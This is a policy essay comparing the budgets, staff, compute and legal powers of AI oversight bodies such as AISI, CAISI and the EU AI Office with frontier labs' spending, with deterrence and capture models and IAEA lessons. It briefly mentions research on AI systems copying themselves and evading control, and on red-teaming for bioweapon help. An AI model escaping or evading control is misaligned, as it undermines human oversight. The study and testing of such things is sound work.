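# Which regulatory functions need resources to match industry, and which do not

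## What a regulator does and what resource parity would mean

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A few governments have set up public bodies to test those models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The labs outspend these bodies hundreds of times over. People who work on AI oversight disagree about how much that gap matters, and it may matter more for some of an overseer's functions than for others.

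DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. A footnote says the money is to "maintain current operations". A package in the October 2026 budget adds £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27, the addition would bring AISI's budget to £90 million a year. If it were all spent in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million and the others would stay at £60 million.

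Anthropic's costs are also public, because the company had to disclose them before listing its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.6 billion in the second. At the exchange rate implied by the October announcement, £60 million is about $80 million, which Anthropic spent roughly every ten hours from July to September.

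OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its figures reach the public through the press. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its spending for 2025. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which imply costs of about $23.5 billion for the quarter. The $45 billion is the cash burn OpenAI expects for all of 2026. Burn is cash going out minus cash coming in, so it understates what OpenAI spends.

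The largest technology firms, which build most of the data centres, spend far more still. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at a total of $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. That total is around ten thousand times AISI's planned annual budget. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the first four firms alone will spend more than $720 billion, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

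Ratios like these somewhat overstate the gap. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and SpaceX's includes rockets. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so adding the builders' spending to the labs' spending counts some of the same machines twice. Much of a lab's money also goes on running models for paying customers, which no overseer has to do. But no plausible correction closes the gap. Even if half of Anthropic's third-quarter expenses are excluded, the company outspends a £60 million AISI by more than four hundred to one.

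The gap between public and private resources extends beyond oversight. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for AI of every kind between 2013 and 2024. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

### Six functions

"Regulation" is a loose word for several jobs that have little in common except the public body doing them. Six are worth keeping apart.

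Rulemaking means writing obligations that bind firms. For example, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Standard-setting details how firms can meet their obligations, and the standards are often voluntary. In July 2025, for instance, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

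In a review of submissions, the regulator judges what a firm hands over. This may be trial data that a medicines agency reads before a drug goes on sale, an aircraft design, a written safety argument or an AI model to test. In an on-site inspection, inspectors go to where the activity happens. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants and compare the material they find with the operator's accounts. One practical difference is that a reviewer starts from evidence the firm has chosen, while an inspector can look for other evidence on site.

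Continuous monitoring is oversight that runs all the time, through resident staff, instruments or data feeds. For example, a sensor in a power station's chimney can log sulphur dioxide hour by hour. The last function is independent frontier research, in which a body outside the labs looks for capabilities or risks at the edge of the technology that nobody has yet described. The AI Security Institute lists such work on its website, including studies of how well AI systems can copy themselves without human help or evade attempts to control them.

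AISI does not perform all six functions. It calls itself a research organisation, and it spends its budget mainly on research and on testing models, which is a form of review. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Comparing £60 million with a lab's spending is therefore a comparison for review and research only, and does not indicate what AI inspectors or lawyers drafting rules would cost.

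### Money, staff, compute and access

Resource parity means that an overseer has money, staff or computing power comparable to those of the firms it oversees. It can match them in one of these but not the others, as AISI illustrates.

AISI's funding is nowhere near parity with the labs', as the figures above show. It has a little over 100 technical staff, while the labs have thousands of employees. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Person for person, AISI may already be close to the labs in expertise. Some tasks depend on expertise more than headcount. For example, adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can follow a difficult safety argument. If there are hundreds of arguments to review, headcount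 matters too.

Compute, the power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is hard to compare. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its capital spending over the same six months was only $482 million, which Tully (2026) found surprisingly small in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The company rents most of its machines, so the hardware it owns is a very poor measure of the compute it uses.

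AISI reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in Britain's public research machines, some 25 times its annual budget. On paper, this makes the compute gap far narrower than the money gap, but the compute figures for AISI and Anthropic measure different things. The £1.5 billion is the value of facilities that AISI shares with other researchers, while Anthropic's $8.945 billion is what one company consumed in half a year.

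A government that wants more compute can also rent it. Stanford HAI points out that many privately owned clusters are open to public bodies through commercial cloud services, though the price may be high. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. A regulator that needs many chips for three weeks of testing and none for the next three would presumably pay the higher short-term price. Compute parity is still largely a matter of money. Staff parity is less so, because a government cannot simply rent a team that knows how a frontier model behaves.

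Access is the right to enter a site, read internal documents, question employees or test a model before release. It differs from funding and compute because a legislature can grant it without spending anything, and no budget will buy it from a firm that refuses. Without it, even a well-funded overseer can test only what any customer can, though more thoroughly. AISI's website lists pre-deployment access to models as a resource alongside funding and compute, which is understandable because the institute needs all three to do its work.

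A regulator with the legal power to demand documents from a firm still needs money to pay people to read them. AISI's access comes from agreements with the major developers, which are a weaker basis than a statute because a company can decline to renew them.

### How the cost of a function grows

A budget that is tiny compared with an industry may be ample or far too small, depending on the cost driver, which is the quantity that makes the work more expensive as it grows. A passport office's cost driver is the number of applications. The nation's wealth affects the office only to the extent that richer people travel more.

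A simple formula captures most of what matters:

C = F + a·S^e

Here C is the yearly cost of carrying out a function to a given quality. F is the fixed cost, which the body pays however little work comes in. It covers a building, a legal team and core staff who understand the technology. S is the cost driver, and a is the cost of its first unit. The exponent e is the elasticity, the percentage by which the second term rises when S rises by one percent.

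A lighthouse costs the same whether ten ships pass or a hundred, so e is 0. A translator who charges by the page costs ten times as much for ten times the pages, so e is 1. A storage tank falls in between, because the steel it needs grows with its surface area while the amount it holds grows with its volume. A tank that holds ten times as much needs less than five times the steel, so e is about two thirds. Any value below 1 means economies of scale.

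Suppose that F is £5 million and a is £1 million. The total cost, in millions of pounds, is then:

| Elasticity | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| e = 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| e = 1 | 6 | 15 | 105 |

When S rises from 1 to 10, the second term stays the same for e = 0, rises about fourfold for e = 0.6 and rises tenfold for e = 1. Any growth in the total is proportionally smaller because the fixed cost F does not change. Even with e = 1, the first tenfold increase in S multiplies the total by only 2.5, while the next multiplies it by 7. While F dominates a young agency's budget, anyone studying the agency can mistake a function whose cost will eventually grow in step with its driver for one whose cost hardly grows.

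The elasticity of the total cost is e multiplied by the second term's share of the total, or e·aS^e/(F + aS^e). In the bottom row of the table, it is 0.17 at S = 1, 0.67 at S = 10 and 0.95 at S = 100.

Industry spending affects the cost only through the driver S, and the link may be strong, weak or absent. If S rises by g percent when industry spending rises by one percent, the second term of the cost grows in proportion to industry spending raised to the power g·e. The big firms' capital spending nearly tripled over two years. If a function's driver tripled too, its variable cost tripled with e at 1 and roughly doubled with e at 0.6. If the driver did not change, the extra half a trillion dollars a year of industry spending did not change the regulator's cost.

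The value of g probably varies. Anthropic's expenses rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because short-term compute became more expensive, so spending can rise without adding any activity to oversee. Higher spending can also buy more chips for a building that an inspector already visits, or fund new buildings or more models, and each would increase a different driver.

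The formula also separates two meanings of "keeping up with industry". The first is about growth, and means that the overseer's budget has to rise in proportion to industry's. That holds in the long run if g·e is about 1. The second is about level, and means that the budget has to be comparable in size, which depends on a. If a function always costs a thousandth of what industry spends, its budget must triple whenever industry's does, but it never comes close to parity. Most of the worry about AISI's £60 million is about level. The flat budget to 2029/30 raises the question of growth, which is more awkward for the government, because a flat budget keeps the quality of the work steady only where g·e is near zero or the staff keep finding cheaper methods. Otherwise the detection probability, the chance that the checking finds a violation that exists, falls each year even though the budget is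 on plan.

Delegation also changes who pays. A firm's own employees, or auditors it hires, carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, so the firm pays part of C. A small public budget may therefore be supplemented by a large private one.

For each of the six functions, then, there are two things to establish: what S is, and whether S rises when industry spends more.

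## The case for matching industry's resources

Most people who want stronger AI oversight ask governments to match the labs' expertise. They want public employees who understand frontier models as well as the labs' own researchers do, and who have enough compute to study them. More money is mainly a way to get those people, and hardly any advocates ask a government to spend as much as the labs do.

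The sums involved are small by the labs' standards. CAISI has about $15 million this year, while AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A draft bill by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Anthropic spent that much about every thirteen hours in the third quarter of 2026. A more modest bill stops at $20 million because House appropriators set a ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what AISI does, which compares CAISI with another government's testing body rather than with a lab.

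Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Commission's AI Office to have at least 200 staff in its safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year.

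Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make the most ambitious proposal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They use "public AI" to mean data centres, data and models that the government owns and runs, together with the kind of regulation that governs public utilities. They argue that the government "needs its own AI capabilities", which public employees and non-profit researchers could use to build frontier models and test their safety. They don't estimate the total cost, but they question whether the $455 million requested for an AI programme at the Department of Energy would be enough. They want public AI to exist alongside the private industry, not to match its spending. They also insist that "public capacity requires people", and blame decades of contracting out for the government's lack of staff. Harvard's Ash Center likewise recommends recruiting technical staff into government to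 build, evaluate and deploy public AI.

Four arguments support these demands. They concern the regulator's dependence on firms for information, undiscovered risks, pay and speed.

### Depending on the firm for information

The lab that builds a frontier model is the first to learn most of what anyone knows about it. A regulator needs this knowledge to make decisions, such as how long a model needs testing before release. If its own staff can't work out the answer, they have to ask the lab. The lab has a stake in the answer and can slant it without lying, for example by choosing which results to present. The regulator's decisions then lean towards the lab's interests, even if every official is honest.

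In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Von Knebel argues that this is the normal condition of AI regulation. The regulated firms hold almost all the necessary expertise, which makes regulators vulnerable to capture, in which they serve the industry at the public's expense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios (2024) that on visits to Washington he was "made uneasy by how much information we have" compared with lawmakers.

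The political scientist Nolan McCarty worked out the theory for finance in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014). He starts from the debates that followed the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when one camp wanted to break up large banks, another wanted the government to stay out, and a third wanted to keep the banks as they were and strengthen their regulators. The third camp won, so much depended on whether regulators could understand what they were regulating. Moss and Carpenter summarise the argument in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, writing that ambiguous information and a lack of expertise can together defeat "even the most benevolent regulator". A common remedy for capture is to divide an industry among several agencies so that no single one can collude with it, but this may make matters worse because each agency then has less expertise.

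McCarty later developed a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy area, the more the outcome favours the firm.

A much simpler calculation than McCarty's shows why an honest regulator might defer to a firm. Suppose the right testing period averages 60 days but varies between models, with a standard deviation, σ, of 20 days. The firm knows the right period for each model, and the regulator knows only the average. The loss from a wrong period is the square of the error in days. If the regulator decides alone, it requires 60 days every time, and its expected loss is σ², or 400. If it lets the firm decide, the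 firm chooses a period b = 15 days too short, and the loss is b², or 225. The regulator does better by deferring to the firm, although every model then gets 15 days too little testing.

Deferring to the firm is the better choice whenever its bias, b, is smaller than the regulator's uncertainty, σ. A more complex technology raises σ, so a sensible regulator tolerates more bias. If hiring specialists narrows the regulator's uncertainty to 10 days, the loss from deciding alone is only 100, and the regulator should stop deferring even though its staff still know less than the firm's. The calculation therefore supports giving the regulator enough expertise to overrule the firm, which is less than it would need to match the firm.

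Critics of the capture argument say that dependence proves much less than it seems to. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call something capture only if there is a defensible account of the public interest, policy has shifted away from it and towards the industry, and there is evidence that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it. A regulator can rely on a lab for information without meeting any of these conditions. McCarty himself accepts that a result that favours industry may sometimes be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

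That is a good reason to be careful with the word "capture", but the public still loses 15 days of testing in the example, even though nobody has captured the regulator. There is also some evidence that in-house expertise helps. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's work on three US public health agencies that developed their own scientific competence and kept more distance from industry than the federal firearms bureau kept from gun dealers. However, the politics of guns differ from those of food and medicine in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

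A regulator that challenges firms may also learn less from them. Reiss (2014) points out that industry often has information nobody else has, and more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. Similarly, in McCarty's 2017 model, a firm invests less in regulating itself when its aims differ from the agency's. Supporters of stronger oversight can answer that the law should compel disclosure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes reporting requirements and whistleblower protections to give regulators "visibility" into how labs develop their models. But this requires legal powers as well as resources.

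A regulator could also choose rules that take little expertise to apply. Weber (2012) argues for this approach to banking in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*. A structural rule might, for example, limit which kinds of business a bank can combine. *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world* adds that complex financial regulation causes regulators to make mistakes. For AI, though, someone still has to know enough to set the right limits and notice when they need to change.

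### Risks that nobody outside the lab has found

A tester can look only for dangers that someone has thought of. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. If only the labs discover such capabilities, an outside overseer can test only for those the labs choose to disclose. Doubling its testing staff would make it more likely to detect those risks, but would do almost nothing to reveal others. On this argument, an overseer needs its own researchers to look for new risks, even if its routine testing is excellent.

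The researchers in turn need compute. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, fears a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to chips and AI models can do the research that holds labs accountable (panel remarks reported in Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). Sitaraman and Pascal argue for public funding on the grounds that private companies do too little safety research, because it benefits everyone, including their competitors.

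AISI's record gives the argument some support. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. AISI, the better-funded body, apparently found more. But in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so politics may explain part of the difference. AISI also found these vulnerabilities with a tiny fraction of a lab's budget, which weakens any claim that outsiders need to match a lab's spending.

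Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good technology-specific rules require, and that the attempt produces rules shaped by the largest firms. He would rely mostly on courts applying general law, such as the law of fraud and of compensation for harm, to new cases. This suits one of his examples, a chatbot that defames someone, but it works less well for a biological weapon, one of the dangers that concern Anderljung and colleagues, because compensation comes after the damage. Regulators who can't learn everything may still learn enough to prevent some of the worst outcomes.

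Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate a more practical objection, that public AI would cost too much and that the government couldn't build or hire fast enough. In response, they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. These examples show that the US government can do difficult technical work when it is willing to pay for it, but not that it can do so on a regulator's usual budget.

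### Pay and hiring

A regulator that needs people with the labs' skills has to recruit from the same small pool. The EU AI Office has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay very low taxes. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and a few earn hundreds of millions, according to Transformer. A million dollars is more than eight times the top salary the AI Office advertised. Dragos Tudorache, who oversaw the drafting of the AI Act in the European Parliament, said in a Reuters story carried by Fox News that the biggest problem would be enforcement and "getting people for this".

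Matching the labs' pay would cost far less than matching their spending. A hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, or about 0.14% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter expenses. That is more than AISI's entire planned annual budget of about $80 million. A government could therefore afford pay parity for a small team, but the agencies could not on their current budgets.

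Some AI specialists will work for less than the market rate, and Fortune (2024) suggested that a sense of public purpose might attract them to a government that can't afford to pay it. Several well-known researchers have moved into government. Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to AISI, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at CAISI. The EU AI Office has recruited from Google and the University of Oxford. But The Stack found that AISI's job adverts also offer generous allowances on top of civil-service salaries. And a few prominent hires are weak evidence that an agency could fill 200 technical posts in the same way.

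Pay is only one obstacle to recruitment. Hiring at the EU AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office can employ only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. By August 2025, AISI had about 250 staff. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI that year.

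Even an agency with money can fail to hire enough staff. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for the civil service and doesn't regulate anyone, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024/25. Its parent department blamed recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). Better pay might have shortened the delays, but with £7 million unspent, a bigger total budget wouldn't have helped by itself.

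Government jobs used to offer security in exchange for lower pay, but in the United States that security is weakening. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) describes a policy that lets the administration remove protections against dismissal from 50,000 career civil servants. The article warns that if the policy survives a court challenge, an official who finds a favoured company's model unsafe could lose their job. CAISI has already had a similar problem with its leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

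The capture argument is also a reason to be wary of recruiting from the labs. McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields develop careers and training "more autonomous from the regulated industry", because officials who expect to return to a firm may hesitate to upset it. But a government that needs expertise this year has little choice but to hire from the labs, because training its own specialists would take longer. It would also have to pay those specialists enough to stay.

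### Keeping up with new models

A slow regulator may be judging outdated systems. If labs replace their models every six months and a review takes three, each model is in use for half its life before its review is finished, unless the lab has to wait for the review before release. Rules can also fall behind. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that "reasoning" systems gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training may miss. The law also refers to "models", although the risk may come from larger systems and agents built around them. Caputo asks how the AI Office will divide its scarce resources among companies if more of them reach the frontier by different routes.

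Advocates of public capacity face the same difficulty. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that policy papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's are often six months out of date, which is "an eternity in the AI industry". Lockwood means this as a criticism of their proposal, but it also supports their demand for technical staff in government, because officials who work with current systems every day are less likely to write rules for old ones.

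More staff can speed up a review only if they can divide the work, and they can't shorten a delay that the law requires. Dickinson blames much of the slowness of US rulemaking on mandatory procedures and the risk of lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators could use AI agents to streamline permits, licences and other approvals. That might save a lot of staff time, but it wouldn't shorten a public consultation that must stay open for 60 days.

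Speed is also of little use if nobody has to act on the results. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, and that CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. Neither the rest of the federal government nor the labs were legally required to listen to CAISI.

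## The case that a small budget suffices when the law gives power and access

Even with ten times its budget, CAISI could not have obliged anyone to act on its evaluations. People who think a regulator can stay small argue that legal powers can achieve much of what others expect from a larger budget. Heavy fines can give firms a reason to comply even if inspectors rarely visit. The law can require a firm to prove that its product is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is unsafe. It can also make industry pay for private overseers, so that government only has to supervise the overseers.

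### Fines and detection

The economist Gary Becker set out the logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this leads to a short inequality. The firm complies when

p·F ≥ g

A penalty deters cheating when the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. A regulator needs staff to raise the probability of detection, but a legislature can raise the penalty at almost no cost. If the legislature doubles the penalty, the regulator can catch half as many offenders and deter cheating just as well.

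Suppose a lab has revenue of $30 billion a year and the law caps fines at 3% of revenue. The largest possible fine is $900 million. If the lab would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test, the regulator has to catch a little more than one violation in five (a p of about 0.22) to deter it. If the lab would gain $1 billion, no amount of checking is enough, because the lab would come out $100 million ahead even if it were caught every time.

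The 3% cap in this example comes from Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Act's higher cap of 7% is for banned practices such as social scoring, not for the ordinary duties of a frontier lab. So a fine under Article 101 can't deter a large lab from a violation worth more than 3% of its previous year's revenue, however much the Commission spends on enforcement.

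A percentage cap helps a small regulator a lot because the fine grows with the firm. If the lab's revenue and its gain from cheating both triple, the necessary detection probability, p, is still 0.22. On this reasoning, the regulator doesn't need to catch a larger share of violations just because the industry has become richer.

The gain from cheating may not rise with revenue, though. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were more than twice its revenue. At those rates, 3% of revenue is about 1.3% of costs, so a shortcut that cut costs by more than that would save the company more than the largest fine. The Act also bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose revenue has since tripled would pay at most 1% of its current revenue.

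California's SB 53 is much weaker on this measure because it allows the state's attorney general to seek at most $1 million per violation. To deter the $200 million shortcut, the state would need to find 200 separate violations and win every case. The cap is also fixed, so it deters less as the labs grow.

Besides fines, a lab caught lying about safety may lose customers or face lawsuits. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the lab in the illustration earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a ban of a little over six weeks would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine. The threat of a longer ban could deter lying even when the lab stands to gain much more, without any extra inspectors. But officials may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people use at work, and a lab that expects them to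 hesitate will take the threat less seriously.

The p in the inequality is the chance that the firm ends up paying, which depends on more than detection. Suppose inspectors find half of all violations, the government lets them pursue half of those, and courts uphold 80% of the fines. Then p is 0.2, slightly too low to deter the $200 million shortcut. If better-funded inspectors found three quarters of violations, p would rise to 0.3. If instead the government stopped blocking cases, p would rise to 0.4 with the same inspectors.

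Deterrence has two weaknesses that a higher fine doesn't fix. The regulator can't observe how much a firm stands to gain from a violation, and a lab that expects to beat its rivals to a valuable product may put that gain far above any outsider's estimate. Deterrence also works only on violations that a firm chooses to commit, so a fine won't deter a lab that doesn't know its model is dangerous.

### Making the firm prove its case

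If a regulator has to prove that a model is unsafe, the lab gains by saying little, because the model stays on sale while the regulator investigates. If the lab has to prove that the model is safe before releasing it, delay costs the lab money, so it has good reason to answer questions quickly. The lab also pays for the tests, which leaves the regulator to judge the evidence without having to produce most of it.

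Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, partly work this way. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if it can't verify the state's compliance. Baker calls this principle "guilty until verified innocent", but adds that the IAEA doesn't fully follow it. In practice, the agency seems to report only cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

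A duty to give access also makes violations easier to detect. Inspectors may never find a test result that a lab has hidden, but they always know when the lab has refused to let them in. For refusal, p is therefore close to 1 even if the regulator spends nothing on detection. The AI Act's 3% fine covers failure to supply information or to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, the lab with $30 billion in revenue would refuse access only if hiding something was worth more than $0.9 billion to it.

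In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments begin regulating AI with broad principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and leave the labs to work out how to comply. The proposal assumes that regulators have limited expertise and are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

Schuett and colleagues also want governments to "urgently build up regulatory capacity", even though their argument may seem to support a small regulator, partly because principles cost more to enforce than specific rules. An official can check fairly easily whether a lab ran a required test, but needs to know a lot about AI to decide whether the lab's whole approach is safe. Placing the burden of proof on the firm saves money on gathering evidence and writing rules, but the regulator must spend some of the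 savings on people who can judge the firm's evidence. Without them, it can only approve nearly everything or block nearly everything, with little regard to that evidence.

### Private overseers paid by industry

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose moving much of the expert work out of government. (Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who worried about how little lawmakers knew, and his company would be among those regulated.) In their model, government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every firm in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, monitors the firm and can collect fines.

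Firms may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investors and engineers to inventing better ways to oversee AI. They doubt that public employees would have the incentives or the support to do this, even if governments could hire the best engineers.

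In the proposal's example for biological weapons, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to make models give dangerous help. A group of experts licenses companies whose testing warrants "high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce such weapons. The government pays for the expert group, and the developers pay for the testing.

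The possible savings are large where there are many companies. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government that oversees five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With ten regulators, the government saves money as long as overseeing each one costs, on average, less than 100 times as much as overseeing one company.

Frontier AI has only a few firms, so the savings would be much smaller. If five labs used three private regulators, government would have three bodies to watch instead of five, and each of the three might well be harder to assess than a lab. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators would be difficult to sustain with only two or three developers, because each regulator must have several clients and face a real risk of losing them.

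A private regulator is also paid by the firms it oversees, and experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit suggest that this creates a serious temptation to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark themselves give two cautionary examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. And the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing to certify much of Boeing's own work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

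Supervising private regulators takes expertise too. An official who can't tell whether a lab has tested its model properly will also struggle to tell whether a private company has checked those tests properly. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more in-house experts and robust funding, and that their model would ease the hiring problem without removing it. They expect some relief because several regulators would give government several sources of data, each regulator would have a motive to expose rivals who cheat, and industry would pay part of the bill.

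How much this helps depends on whether officials can measure outcomes. A government can compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators without understanding the software, but it can't do this for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator allows one catastrophe every 50 years on average and a strict one allows one every 500 years. The lax regulator has about a 90% chance of getting through its first five years without a catastrophe, and the strict one has about a 99% chance. A clean record hardly distinguishes them, so the government's experts have to judge the testing itself. They would have to do this in the biological weapons example, and a small team of excellent people might manage it, though a small team of generalists would not.

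*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which set safety and security standards and audit each participating lab once a year. In return, a certified lab is protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when a user's misuse of its model causes the harm. The lab loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

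The commission could license private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad authority to make rules. Ball argues that because only a few firms build frontier systems, the state can keep track of them without a huge increase in its capacity.

If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every lab that uses that body loses its protection, including labs that did nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument but thinks it would stop labs from all choosing the most lenient body. It would also give labs a reason to watch each other. But it might make the commission reluctant to revoke a licence, especially if most of the industry used the same body.

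In Becker's terms, the penalty F for leaving or failing the scheme is the liability the lab would then face. A lab that expects $50 million a year in successful misuse claims has a good reason to pay $20 million for certification, but one that expects to win every lawsuit has almost no reason to. Ball suggests that labs might also value certification highly as a mark of good reputation, because they want to sell to companies in regulated industries, and that this could perhaps matter more to them than a standard government fine.

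The protection has a drawback for the public, because a certified lab has less to fear from the courts. If its private overseer is careless, the lab may face less pressure than it did before it joined. Ball mentions a compromise in which full protection would end at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, courts would presume that the lab had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise. The people harmed would still bear the burden of proof, rather than the lab having to show that its model is safe.

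Expertise is a difficulty here too, because non-experts would struggle with the commission's main task of deciding whether an applicant is technically capable of certifying frontier labs. Ball would reserve some seats for the heads of technical agencies and appoint outside researchers, including academics, to others. The private bodies would probably have to recruit from the labs, and some of their staff might own lab shares. Ball suggests making staff sell these shares and limiting the proportion who come from industry. The proposal would need few public experts, but it would depend heavily on them.

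### Authority in Iraq and Iran

Some of the best evidence that authority can matter more than money comes from Iraq. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors twice a year visited the facilities Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these included two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, and took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

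After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty Iraqi sites, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha as containing nuclear material. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, close to buildings the inspectors visited. In a training series from PNNL, a US national laboratory, a safeguards specialist says the lesson of Iraq was that inspectors needed assurance about undeclared activities even at places they knew.

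With a larger budget, the IAEA could have made more visits to the same quarter of the site. Suppose inspectors can enter a quarter of the places where a violation might occur, and find 80% of the violations there. If violations are evenly spread, inspectors will find 20% of them overall. Perfect inspections would raise that only to 25%, while access to half the places would double it to 40%. In practice, access has an even greater advantage over better inspections, because cheats choose places that inspectors can't enter.

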